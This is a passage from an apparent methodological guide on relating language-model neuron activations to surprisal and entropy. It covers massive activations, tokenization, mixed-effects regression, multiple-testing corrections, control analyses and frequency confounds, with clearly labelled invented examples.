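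Massive activations are values in the residual stream, but neurons produce them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) identifies the MLP as their main source and reports that the affected tokens reach hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input channel to one MLP controls whether a token develops them. When the value in that channel is extreme enough, it dominates both factors in the gated neurons' activations, so the activations grow roughly with its square. The layer's output is then mainly a mixture of a few neurons' output vectors. Using write norms instead of residual-stream norms doesn't avoid the problem, because those few neurons will have enormous write norms on the same few tokens.

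Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much these tokens dominate. In each model's middle layer, they found the direction along which the residual-stream vectors vary most and calculated its share of the total variance. They repeated this without each text's first position, then also without special tokens, such as the marker that many tokenizers add at the beginning of a text.

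| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping one token per text removes nearly all of the dominance in GPT-2 and Llama, but almost none in Pythia and Qwen, because other tokens in those models have massive activations too. How the text is prepared also matters. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its beginning marker, dropping the first position lowered the share only from 98.2 to 91.3 per cent.

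Filtering tokens by norm is more general, but it can fail. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, filtering out every token whose norm was more than five times the median removed 0.8 per cent of tokens and cut the share from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result. But in a late layer, the cutoff of 20 removed no tokens, and the share stayed at 75 per cent.

The norm of the residual stream is the measure most affected by a single dominant direction. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between a vector's norm and its position along that direction. The norm in that layer therefore measures almost only this position. They also tested how the direction relates to token frequency and surprisal.

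This can produce a correlation by itself, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1,000 tokens come from eight texts of 125 tokens each. Ordinary tokens have norms of about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and each text's first token has a norm of 3,000. Among the ordinary tokens, the norm is unrelated to the next token's surprisal, which has a standard deviation of 3 bits. At the first token, the model has hardly any context, so suppose the next token's surprisal is 9 bits above average. The correlation over all 1,000 tokens is then about 0.26, entirely because of the eight first tokens.

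The distortion can also hide a real effect. If the correlation among the ordinary tokens were 0.5 and surprisal after the eight first tokens were average, the overall correlation would be about 0.02.

Pairing activations with the *incoming* token's surprisal helps a little because it excludes the first token of a text, which has no surprisal since no prediction precedes it. That token still has an entropy for the next prediction, so an entropy analysis will include it unless the researcher removes it.

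Massive activations are part of how the model works, so it is better to report the affected tokens separately than to delete them silently. The report should separate first positions, special tokens, punctuation and line breaks, and any remaining tokens with extreme norms, and give the size of each group and the cutoff. For residual-stream norms, it should also name the massive dimensions and give the result without them. Torrielli and colleagues define these as the dimensions whose median magnitude is more than ten times the median over all dimensions. This definition could miss a dimension that is enormous on only 1 per cent of tokens, because such rare values barely affect a median, so it makes sense to check the maximum too. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it limits the influence of extreme tokens but doesn't show that they exist.

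### Words that span several tokens

Claims about surprisal are often about words, but tokenizers split many words into pieces, and not always where a linguist would. GPT-2 divides "don't" into "don" and "'t", for example, while a common linguistic standard divides it into "do" and "n't". Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, argue that surprisal has a definite value only once the researcher chooses the units. They regard tokens as the natural choice when the aim is to characterize the model itself. Tokens suit research on neurons well because the model produces one set of activations and one distribution per token.

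An analysis by word needs a way to combine the values of a word's tokens. Surprisals can be added because they are negative log probabilities. Some tokenizers attach a space to the beginning of each word, so no token marks where a word ends. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *The Impact of Token Granularity*, point out that the probabilities of all possible words can then sum to more than one. They correct this by counting the probability of the following space as part of the word.

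Token surprisals add up to the surprisal of the whole word, but activations have no equivalent rule. Suppose a tokenizer splits "carburettor" into three tokens with surprisals of 14, 2 and 0.1 bits. The word's surprisal is 16.1 bits, but the last token, where the model has read the whole word, is highly predictable. The word's surprisal may relate differently to the last token's activation magnitude, the mean magnitude over the three tokens, and the sum of the three magnitudes. The sum also tends to be larger for words with more tokens, even if no neuron responds to surprisal.

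The choice of text units also affects which results we can compare. Kiegeland and colleagues tested several kinds of unit on the reading times of 46 people. Surprisal improved predictions of gaze duration for word-like units but not for single characters. They warn against comparing the sizes of these improvements between units, because the number of observations and the control variables also change. The same warning applies to comparing neurons in two models with different tokenizers, since the number of activations per sentence will differ.

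Entropy is harder to convert from tokens to words than surprisal, because a word's entropy covers every possible word, including those that take several tokens. Most studies of reading use the entropy of the word's first token instead. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, explain that this can only underestimate word entropy. If each word has one tokenization, the relationship is

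$$H(\text{word}) = H(\text{first token}) + \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{remaining tokens} \mid \text{first token})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over first tokens. Suppose two first tokens are equally likely. One is a complete word, and the other begins four equally likely words. First-token entropy is 1 bit. Half the time a further 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so word entropy is 2 bits.

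The error in first-token entropy also varies by part of speech. Clark and colleagues estimated the entropy of the whole next word by having GPT-2 Small generate 512 possible next words at each point and averaging their surprisals. The relative gap between this estimate and first-token entropy was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, probably because more nouns and adjectives span several tokens. First-token entropy therefore distorts the differences in entropy between parts of speech. The sampled estimate predicted reading times better overall, but first-token entropy did significantly better in two of the eight comparisons. Sampling took about 30 seconds per sentence and roughly 350 GB of memory.

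Next-token entropy is usually the right quantity for a study of neurons, and researchers can compute it exactly from the model's output. It only approximates uncertainty about the next word, which matters when researchers interpret it that way or compare their results with human data measured word by word.

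## Building the regression, with a worked example

Once a researcher has chosen an activation measure and matched it to the right surprisal, they can model the test on the reading studies, using the activation measure in place of reading time.

### The procedure

1. Sample whole documents, and set some aside for testing before fitting anything. Surprisal and entropy need room to vary, so the kind of text matters. When G. and Lindsey ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 1.74 nats on web text but 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies, where a regression would have little variation in entropy to work with.
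2. Run the model and record the activation measure at every position. For GPT-2 Small, 100,000 tokens give about 3.7 billion activations, which take up roughly 7 GB at two bytes each.
3. Compute the predictors for the same positions.
4. Fit the baseline, with log frequency, position, token length and repetition.
5. Add the incoming token's surprisal and fit again.
6. Add the entropy of the distribution that token came from and fit a third time.
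7. Compare the three regressions on the test documents.

Each baseline property could make surprisal look more important than it is. Rare tokens tend to be surprising, and rarity can be the better predictor, as *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found for ratings of how novel a metaphor is. Surprisal usually falls as the context grows, so a neuron whose activation rises or falls with position will correlate with it. Long tokens are usually rarer than short ones. A name is easier to predict the second time it appears, and some neurons may respond to the repetition itself.

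For one neuron, the full regression is

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r_t + \beta_2 \log t + \beta_3 \ell_t + \beta_4 c_t + \gamma s_t + \delta H_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the activation magnitude at position $t$, $r_t$ is the token's rarity (its negative log frequency), $\ell_t$ is its length in characters, and $c_t$ is 1 if the token has already occurred in the document and 0 otherwise. The error $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of $y_t$ not explained by the predictors. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the change in magnitude per bit of surprisal among tokens with the same values of the other predictors.

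The entropy of the next prediction, $H_{t+1}$, belongs in a separate regression. The activation helps produce $H_{t+1}$, and controlling for a result of the activation can distort $\gamma$.

A convenient measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in magnitude that a regression accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}, \qquad \Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{with surprisal}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}$$

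where $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted magnitude, $\bar{y}$ is the average, and the sums run over the test tokens. On test documents the gain can be negative, which Wilcox and colleagues treat as a sign of overfitting, with the same meaning as no gain at all.

### Tokens from one document are not independent

Suppose a neuron is active on legal language, and the sample includes a contract of 1,000 tokens. The neuron will be fairly active throughout the contract, which may also be more predictable than most documents because contracts are full of stock phrases. An ordinary regression treats the contract as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence that the neuron is more active on predictable tokens, although it is closer to a single piece of evidence.

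A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If each document has $m$ tokens, the true variance of the estimated $\gamma$ exceeds the variance the ordinary regression reports by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_s\,\rho_\varepsilon$$

where $\rho_s$ is the correlation between the surprisals of two tokens from the same document (after removing what the baseline explains) and $\rho_\varepsilon$ is the same correlation for the errors. With 1,000 tokens per document and both correlations at only 0.1, the factor is about 11. A sample of 100,000 tokens then carries as much information about $\gamma$ as roughly 9,100 independent ones.

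A mixed-effects regression builds this dependence into the equation. For position $t$ in document $d$, where the token is of type $w$ (every occurrence of "bank" is the same type),

$$y_{dt} = \beta_0 + \boldsymbol{\beta} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{dt} + (\gamma + g_d)\, s_{dt} + \delta H_{dt} + u_d + v_w + \varepsilon_{dt}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}_{dt}$ holds the four baseline properties. The terms $u_d$, $v_w$ and $g_d$ are random effects, which the regression treats as draws from normal distributions with mean zero. The term $u_d$ lets the neuron be more active throughout one document than another, and $g_d$ lets the effect of surprisal differ between documents. The term $v_w$ lets the neuron have a different typical magnitude for each token type. The estimate of $\gamma$ then relies more on comparisons of the same token in predictable and unpredictable contexts, which address the question more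 directly.

Random slopes such as $g_d$ can be hard to fit. Clark and colleagues had to drop them from their eye-tracking regressions to make the fitting converge, so only the average reading time varied between readers. Fitting a mixed model to each of 37,000 neurons would also be slow. A faster option is to fit the ordinary regression and estimate its uncertainty with a bootstrap over documents, which means drawing whole documents at random with replacement, recalculating the result, and repeating this many times. Delisle and Tan bootstrapped their correlations in Pythia-1.4B this way, using 87 articles and 200 repetitions. This bootstrap corrects for shared documents but not for shared token types.

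The test set should consist of whole documents for the same reason. Clark and colleagues divided their reading data by reader and sentence number, so the same texts and readers appeared in both the fitting and the test data. With a split like this in a study of neurons, the regression could do better on the test data because it had been fitted to text on the same topics.

### An invented example

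The numbers in this example are made up. Over 100,000 tokens, one neuron's activation magnitude has a correlation of 0.30 with surprisal, so surprisal on its own accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in magnitude. The magnitude also has a correlation of 0.45 with rarity, and surprisal and rarity have a correlation of 0.60 with each other.

If the neuron responded only to rarity, its magnitude would still correlate with surprisal, at 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. The observed correlation is 0.30, so only 0.03 is left to explain. The partial correlation puts this remainder on the usual scale by dividing it by the variation that rarity leaves in each variable:

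$$r_{ys \cdot r} = \frac{0.30 - 0.45 \times 0.60}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.45^2)(1 - 0.60^2)}} = \frac{0.03}{0.714} = 0.042$$

Rarity alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.2025, and adding surprisal raises it to 0.2039. The typical prediction error shrinks by less than 0.1 per cent. The test statistic for surprisal, however, is

$$t = 0.042 \times \sqrt{\frac{100{,}000 - 3}{1 - 0.042^2}} \approx 13$$

Researchers usually call a result significant when $t$ is above about 2, so a $t$ of 13 is strong evidence that the effect isn't exactly zero. But $t$ grows with the square root of the number of tokens. A million tokens would raise it to about 42, and surprisal would predict the neuron's activation just as poorly. The 13 also assumes that tokens are independent. If dependence reduces the effective number of tokens by the factor of 11 from the previous example, $t$ falls to about 4.

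Published gains can be even smaller. Using 770,259 reading-time observations from the Natural Stories corpus, Clark and colleagues found that adding first-token entropy improved the fit by 0.000126 nats per observation, while adding their sampled word entropy improved it by 0.000305. The difference between these gains was significant at $p < 0.001$. In the same units, surprisal's gain is about 0.0009 in the invented example, compared with the 0.012 to 0.040 that Wilcox and colleagues found when using surprisal to predict reading times.

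Even the small remainder may not come from surprisal. Researchers often estimate token frequency from a different collection of texts than the one the model trained on, so the rarity in the regression is only approximate. Suppose the neuron responds only to true rarity, and measured rarity correlates 0.95 with true rarity. If the measurement errors are random, this would produce all three correlations in the example. Surprisal would then get a significant coefficient only because it helps correct for the errors in measured rarity.

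Controlling for rarity may understate the effect of surprisal. Of the R² of 0.2039, surprisal adds 0.0014 beyond rarity, rarity adds 0.1139 beyond surprisal, and the remaining 0.0886 could belong to either. If rare tokens affected the neuron only by being surprising, controlling for rarity would hide much of a real effect. We can rule that out in this example, because the magnitude would then correlate with rarity at only 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, and the actual correlation is 0.45. In other cases the correlations may not be enough to rule it out.

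### Separating surprisal from entropy

Surprisal and entropy overlap because entropy is the surprisal the model expects. We can write the incoming token's surprisal as

$$s_t = H_t + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the excess surprisal. On text that the model sampled from its own probabilities, $e_t$ averages zero in every context and so has no correlation with entropy. Suppose entropy has a standard deviation of 2 bits and excess surprisal one of 3 bits. Surprisal then has a standard deviation of about 3.6 bits, and its correlation with entropy is 2/3.6, or about 0.55. On text written by people, excess surprisal and entropy may be correlated, which would change this figure.

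In Clark and colleagues' study, entropy generally improved the predictions more when they removed surprisal from the baseline, presumably because the overlap between the two let entropy account for part of surprisal's effect.

Replacing surprisal with excess surprisal separates what the model expected before the token arrived from what the token added. It doesn't change the fit, because

$$\gamma s_t + \delta H_t = \gamma (s_t - H_t) + (\gamma + \delta) H_t$$

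Both versions make identical predictions and have the same $R^2$, but entropy's coefficient means something different in each. For a neuron that responds only to surprisal, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, entropy's coefficient is 0 in the version with surprisal and 1 in the version with excess surprisal, even though the neuron has no separate response to uncertainty. A paper that reports an "effect of entropy" therefore has to state which other predictor was in the regression.

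G. and Lindsey divide excess surprisal by entropy, which suits their question about relative changes in entropy. In a regression on activations, the plain difference, surprisal minus entropy, is safer because the ratio can become very large when entropy is low. A token with an entropy of 0.02 nats and a surprisal of 0.5 nats has a ratio of 24, and a few such tokens could dominate the fit.

The effect may also depend on whether surprisal is above or below entropy. Pimentel and colleagues say that a reader sets aside too little time for a word when its entropy is smaller than its surprisal, and they expected this to slow the reading of the next word. A neuron might likewise respond when a token is more surprising than expected but not when it is less surprising. To allow for this, the regression can include the positive and negative values of $s_t - H_t$ as two predictors, each with its own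 coefficient.

### Curved relations and mostly silent neurons

A neuron might be most active when surprisal is medium and barely active when it is low or high, in which case its correlation with surprisal could be zero even though the two are closely related. A simple check is to sort the tokens by surprisal into, say, twenty equal-sized groups and plot the average activation magnitude in each.

A formal test can use a generalized additive model, which replaces $\gamma s_t$ with a smooth curve $f(s_t)$ and penalizes the curve for bending more than the data justify. When Wilcox and colleagues compared curves with straight lines, they kept the baseline terms the same so that only the treatment of surprisal differed. Their baseline also allowed for curved effects of frequency and length. Curved baseline effects matter for neurons too, because if a neuron's activation rises steeply only for the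 rarest tokens, a straight line for rarity will miss part of that rise, and the regression may attribute that part to surprisal.

Many neurons are close to zero on most tokens. One regression on all tokens then mixes up how often the neuron is active with how active it is. It is better to fit two regressions, one for whether the magnitude exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and one for its size on the tokens where it does:

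$$P(|a_t| > \tau) = \mathrm{logistic}(\dots + \gamma_1 s_t), \qquad \log |a_t| = \dots + \gamma_2 s_t \;\text{ if } |a_t| > \tau$$

The dots stand for the baseline terms, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. Activations have no fixed unit, so the threshold should be relative to the neuron's own values, such as a tenth of their 99.9th percentile.

Suppose a neuron is active on 1 per cent of predictable tokens and 3 per cent of improbable ones, always with a magnitude of 4, and half the tokens are of each kind. Improbable tokens make the neuron three times as likely to be active, yet the $R^2$ of a single regression is only 0.005. When $R^2$ is low, we can't accurately predict the activation on a given token from surprisal, but surprisal may still make a large difference to how often the neuron is active. For rarely active neurons, the report should therefore also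 give the change in that rate. It should also give the number of documents that contain the active tokens, because 2,000 active tokens from five documents are weak evidence.

### Testing thousands of neurons

If no neuron in GPT-2 Small had any relation to surprisal, testing all 36,864 at $p < 0.05$ would still flag about 1,840. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated this kind of error by showing pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of the fish appeared to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of locations tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. Some of its activation patterns had a statistically significant correlation with whether a movie review was positive.

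The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 36,864 neurons, $p$ must be below about 0.0000014, or $t$ above about 4.8. This limits the chance of any false finding. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/36,864, and accepts every neuron up to that point. On average, at most 5 per cent of the accepted neurons are false findings, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

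The regressions for all neurons use the same tokens, so one odd document can affect hundreds of neurons at once. A shuffling test handles this better. The researcher shifts the surprisals within each document by a random number of positions, moving values from the end back to the start, then refits every neuron and records the largest $|t|$ in the network. After 100 repetitions, a neuron counts as significant if its $|t|$ on the unshifted data is larger than at least 95 of those maxima.

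None of these corrections addresses the problem in the invented example, where a $t$ of 13 passes easily. With 100,000 independent tokens, a partial correlation of 0.015 is enough to pass Bonferroni. It therefore makes sense to choose a minimum effect in advance, such as a $\Delta R^2$ of 0.01, and to estimate the effect for the selected neurons on new documents. The largest effects in the first sample are partly due to chance, so they will usually shrink in the new documents.

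Trying several versions of a predictor also adds tests. Pimentel and colleagues found that Rényi entropy of order 1/2 consistently predicted reading times better than ordinary entropy. This version depends more on how many words are plausible and less on their exact probabilities. A researcher could try both measures on neurons, but should report both results and count both tests.

Presentation can also mislead. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that the salmon study's only image showed the result *before* correction, which led many readers to misunderstand the study. The improved version in *Go Figure* shows effect sizes along with significance, and fades the weak results that the original hid. For neurons, the equivalent is a plot of $\Delta R^2$ for every neuron, with the significant ones marked.

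### Controls that expose an artifact

A gain on test documents can still have a dull explanation. Four controls help to find it.

| Control | If the gain disappears | If the gain remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle surprisal over all tokens | The original gain did not come from overfitting | The analysis has an error, such as test documents in the fitting data |
| Shuffle surprisal among equally rare tokens | The gain depends on context | The baseline has not fully removed the effect of rarity |
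| Use activations from an untrained network | Training produced the relationship | Token identity or the architecture is enough to produce it |
| Use surprisal from a different model | The neuron is tied to this model's own predictions | The neuron tracks something that makes text hard to predict for both models |

The full shuffle is an easy test to pass because it breaks surprisal's link with rarity along with everything else. In the invented example, it would reduce the raw correlation from 0.30 to about zero whether or not surprisal matters beyond rarity. Shuffling only among equally rare tokens would leave a correlation of about 0.27, which would show that nearly all of the raw correlation comes from rarity.

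*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for turning such controls into a $p$-value. With $B$ shuffled or randomized versions,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of versions with a gain at least as large as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty versions can give a $p$-value as low as 0.048, and a hundred can give 0.0099. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for a single neuron in GPT-2 Small would take more than 737,000 versions, which is another reason to use the largest value in the network.

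For this control, the researcher has to pair the untrained network's activations with the *trained* model's surprisal. The untrained network gives every token a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so its own surprisal is close to 15.6 bits everywhere, which is too uniform to serve as a predictor. The trained model's individual neurons have no counterparts in the untrained network, so the researcher compares the distributions of gains across whole layers.

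Random neurons can show a gain because every token type has its own embedding and its own typical surprisal. A neuron with random weights responds differently to "the" and "carburettor", which may be enough to make its activation correlate with surprisal. In one test from the same paper, simple classifiers trained on each layer of BERT recognized positive reviews much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomized copies of the model.

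Randomizing all the weights, including the embeddings, tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything to them. In Pythia-160M, the trained embeddings of place names alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. With random weights in all the later layers, the last layer still accounted for about 38 per cent.

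The simplest way to get surprisal from another model is to use one with the same tokenizer, such as GPT-2 Medium for neurons in GPT-2 Small. The two sets of surprisals will be very similar, so replacing one with the other may change little. Clark and colleagues got similar results for reading times when they computed entropy with two other small models. A stricter test puts both surprisals in one regression. If the model's own surprisal still improves the fit, the neuron's activation is related to that model's particular predictions. If only the other model's surprisal improves the fit, the neuron probably tracks a property of the text that the other model measures better.

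Random directions are a useful comparison for measures that combine many neurons, such as norms. Delisle and Tan used regressions to predict next-token entropy and surprisal from middle-layer residual-stream vectors in eight models, and tested them on separate articles. The norm alone gave an $R^2$ between 0.02 and 0.06 for entropy. For surprisal, it gave less than 0.07 in five models but 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the best few of 32 random directions also gave about 0.32 when each vector's position along the direction was used instead of its norm. Llama's massive activations occur mainly at the first position, where the next token is hard to predict, so first-position tokens probably explain most of the result. The full vectors predicted entropy much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.62 to 0.76, so the middle layers contain much information about uncertainty that has almost no effect on the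 vector's length.

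## Token frequency and other sources of the same correlation

The baseline regression includes rarity because a neuron that responds only to rare tokens will also correlate with surprisal. How much this control matters depends on how closely the model's surprisal follows token frequency and how much information about frequency reaches its neurons.

### Why rarity and surprisal go together

Let $f(x_t)$ be the share of the training text that a token makes up. Its rarity, $r_t = -\log_2 f(x_t)$, is the surprisal it would have in a model that knew these shares but ignored the context. We can then split the actual surprisal into two parts:

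$$s_t = r_t - g_t, \qquad g_t = \log_2 \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{f(x_t)}$$

The context gain $g_t$ measures, in bits, how much more probable the context makes the token than usual. Suppose "Francisco" is one token in 100,000, which gives it a rarity of about 16.6 bits. After "San", a model might give it a probability of 0.5, so its surprisal is 1 bit and the gain is 16.6 − 1 = 15.6 bits. The gain is negative when the context makes the token less probable than usual.

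If the model's probabilities match the text, context can't raise a token's surprisal on average, so its average surprisal is at most its rarity, meaning its surprisal based on frequency alone. A word that makes up a twentieth of all text can therefore average no more than about 4.3 bits, while a token that occurs once in a million can average up to about 20. Context usually keeps the average well below this limit, but rarer tokens still tend to have higher average surprisal.

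### How rare tokens differ inside a model

A token's embedding is the same in every context. If the embeddings of rare and frequent tokens differ systematically, even an early neuron can respond to rarity without using context.

The LessWrong post *LLMs appear to universally learn a feature in their embeddings* tested 20 models, with 10 million to 70 billion parameters, for a direction in the embeddings that tracks token frequency. It split the embeddings into principal components (the directions along which they vary most), kept the components related to the logarithm of a token's count, and combined them into one direction. Tokens' positions along this direction typically had a correlation of about 0.9 with their log frequencies, and the same was true of the unembeddings. For most models, the counts came from a public collection of web pages rather than the training text. The highest correlation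 came from a small model trained on Shakespeare, for which exact counts were available.

The author built the direction to match frequency, so the result shows that frequency is easy to read from the embeddings, but not that it is one of their most prominent properties. One commenter suggested that the direction might be a by-product of training, because training hardly changes the embeddings of very rare tokens and so leaves them without any other features. Whether the direction is a by-product makes no difference to a regression, because a neuron can respond to it either way.

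It is less clear whether rare tokens have longer or shorter embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have much shorter embeddings. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) reports almost constant lengths across four orders of magnitude of frequency rank in a diffusion language model (one that fills in masked tokens).

The relationship between activation and token frequency may also be nonlinear. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that encode a single token with features that respond to several. Of the single-token features, 66.5 per cent belonged to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, compared with 26.7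 per cent of the others. More common and rarer tokens were both underrepresented. A neuron with this pattern would be most active for tokens of medium frequency, which a single term for log frequency would not capture.

A causal diagram shows where the confound comes from. An arrow means that changing the first thing would change the second.

- Token frequency → embedding → activation
- Token frequency → the model's prediction → surprisal
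- Context → the model's prediction → surprisal
- Context → attention → activation
- How badly the token fits the context, as earlier layers compute it → activation

Only the last arrow would mean that the neuron responds to something like surprisal. Without it, surprisal and activation would still correlate, because token frequency and context each affect both. Controlling for frequency removes only the part of the correlation that frequency causes. Context needs other controls, since it includes the topic, the position and any repeated text.

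### When surprisal is almost the same thing as frequency

*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, the metaphor study mentioned earlier, shows how much the overlap between surprisal and frequency can vary. It uses 15,155 words that annotators had marked as metaphorical, each with a crowd-sourced novelty rating. The surprisals came from Pythia, a family of eight models with public training data and many saved checkpoints, so the researchers could count how often each word had appeared in the training data of the smallest model, Pythia-70M, up to any stage of its training.

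The table gives rank correlations for that model, with frequency coded so that rarer tokens have higher values. The last column is calculated from the other three using the partial-correlation formula.

| Training step | Surprisal and rarity | Surprisal and novelty | Rarity and novelty | Surprisal and novelty, controlling for rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.302 | 0.221 | 0.626 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.679 | 0.435 | 0.632 | 0.01 |
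| 128 | 0.953 | 0.618 | 0.632 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.14 |
| 8,000 | 0.606 | 0.453 | 0.633 | 0.11 |

After 128 training steps, the model had learned little more than how common each word is, so its surprisal mostly reflected word frequency. Surprisal had its highest correlation with novelty at this point (0.618), but almost entirely because of frequency. By step 8,000, the raw correlation had fallen to 0.453, but more of it remained after controlling for word frequency. The checkpoint with the highest raw correlation is therefore one of the worst for studying the effect of context.

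Novelty ratings are not activations, but the same thing would happen with any measure that follows frequency, including the activation magnitude of a neuron.

In the fully trained models, the correlation between surprisal and rarity also fell steadily with model size, from 0.61 in Pythia-70M to 0.44 in Pythia-12B, and the correlation between surprisal and novelty fell from 0.45 to 0.31. As mentioned earlier, larger models tend to fit reading times worse. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, found this tendency strongest for the least frequent words, using four model families and four collections of reading data. All the models learned to predict rare words late in training, and the larger ones learned to predict them better.

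So the same response to frequency will look like a weaker response to surprisal in a larger model. If the neuron in the invented example responded only to rarity, its correlation with surprisal would be 0.27, assuming roughly the overlap found in Pythia-70M, and about 0.20 with surprisals like those of Pythia-12B. This difference would not mean that neurons in the smaller model are more sensitive to surprisal.

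### Frequency from the first layers to the middle ones

The oldest layer-by-layer evidence concerns BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted a multivariate normal distribution to each layer's vectors for 1,000 ordinary English sentences. They scored new tokens by how improbable their vectors were under this distribution. They call the score "surprisal", but it isn't calculated from the model's predictions. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, it equals the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average relative to the usual variation in each direction.

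On 5,000 further sentences, rare tokens scored much higher than frequent ones in the lower layers. The correlation weakened towards the upper layers, but a small correlation remained at the last layer in BERT and RoBERTa. Li and colleagues suggest that the distribution mostly fits the region where frequent tokens lie, leaving rare ones at the edge. They could not explain why the correlation weakens. In the thesis version, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), plots of RoBERTa's vectors show the rarest 20 per cent of tokens in a separate region at every layer plotted. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) also links frequency to a few unusually large dimensions in BERT-type models, most clearly in the early layers.

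Unlike GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa see the words on both sides of a token. If the pattern carries over to GPT-2, frequency alone would produce a raw correlation between activation and surprisal in the lower layers. A correlation that appears only in upper layers is harder to explain by frequency.

For GPT-type models, Delisle and Tan used middle-layer vectors to predict entropy, surprisal and three other targets, including frequency. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that can handle thousands of inputs because it penalizes large coefficients. The table gives the lowest and highest $R^2$ among the eight models.

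| Quantity to predict | Token it belongs to | $R^2$ from the vector's norm | $R^2$ from the full vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log frequency | Current | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Log position | Current | 0.17 to 0.26 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Attention to the first token | Current | 0.00 to 0.17 | 0.19 to 0.94 |
| Entropy of the next prediction | Next | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| Surprisal | Next | 0.02 to 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.55 |

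In GPT-2, the full vector had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for frequency but only 0.26 for surprisal. These scores aren't comparable, because the model has read the token whose frequency is being predicted but not the next token, whose surprisal is being predicted. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model represents frequency far better than predictability. If the probabilities fit the text, the best available guess at the next token's surprisal is the entropy. In the earlier illustration, where entropy had a standard deviation of 2 bits and excess surprisal one of 3, knowing the entropy exactly would give an $R^2$ of only 4/13, or about 0.31, so GPT-2's 0.26 may be close to the maximum.

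Frequency is also an easier target to predict because each token's frequency is fixed. A regression that can identify common tokens can assign each its frequency, and the same tokens appear in the test articles. A fairer comparison would use the incoming token's surprisal, which was not one of the five targets.

The scores do show that a token's frequency is almost fully available to neurons in the middle of the network, so any of them could respond to it.

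The near-zero scores for the norm do not rule out a relationship with token frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, a vector's position along the dominant direction, which the norm mostly measures, had an $R^2$ of only 0.002 for log frequency. But Delisle and Tan found a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.55 between frequency and the position's distance from its average. The linear regression probably missed this relationship because of a few massive activations.

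The rank correlation also changed sign, from about 0.55 at later positions to −0.62 at the first. Part of this reversal may come from the scoring, because first tokens probably lie on one side of the average and most ordinary tokens on the other. So we can't tell from the sign alone whether frequent tokens have longer or shorter vectors.

### Position and the first token

The baseline already includes position, and the table shows that even the norm carries some information about it. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction seems to carry little besides position that the model needs. When Delisle and Tan replaced each vector's value along this direction with the average over all tokens, GPT-2's average surprisal rose from 3.93 to 4.73 nats and Llama's from 2.60 to 4.61. When they instead used the average for the same token position, neither changed by more than 0.004 nats. Qwen-2.5-7B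 still got much worse with the same-position average, so this result does not hold for every model.

A logarithmic term for position may be too simple, because the change from the first token to the second is unlike any later change. The regression can include a separate term for each of the first twenty positions and a smooth curve after that. The researcher can also refit it using only positions after the fiftieth. If the coefficient for surprisal disappears, the effect probably came from the beginnings of texts.

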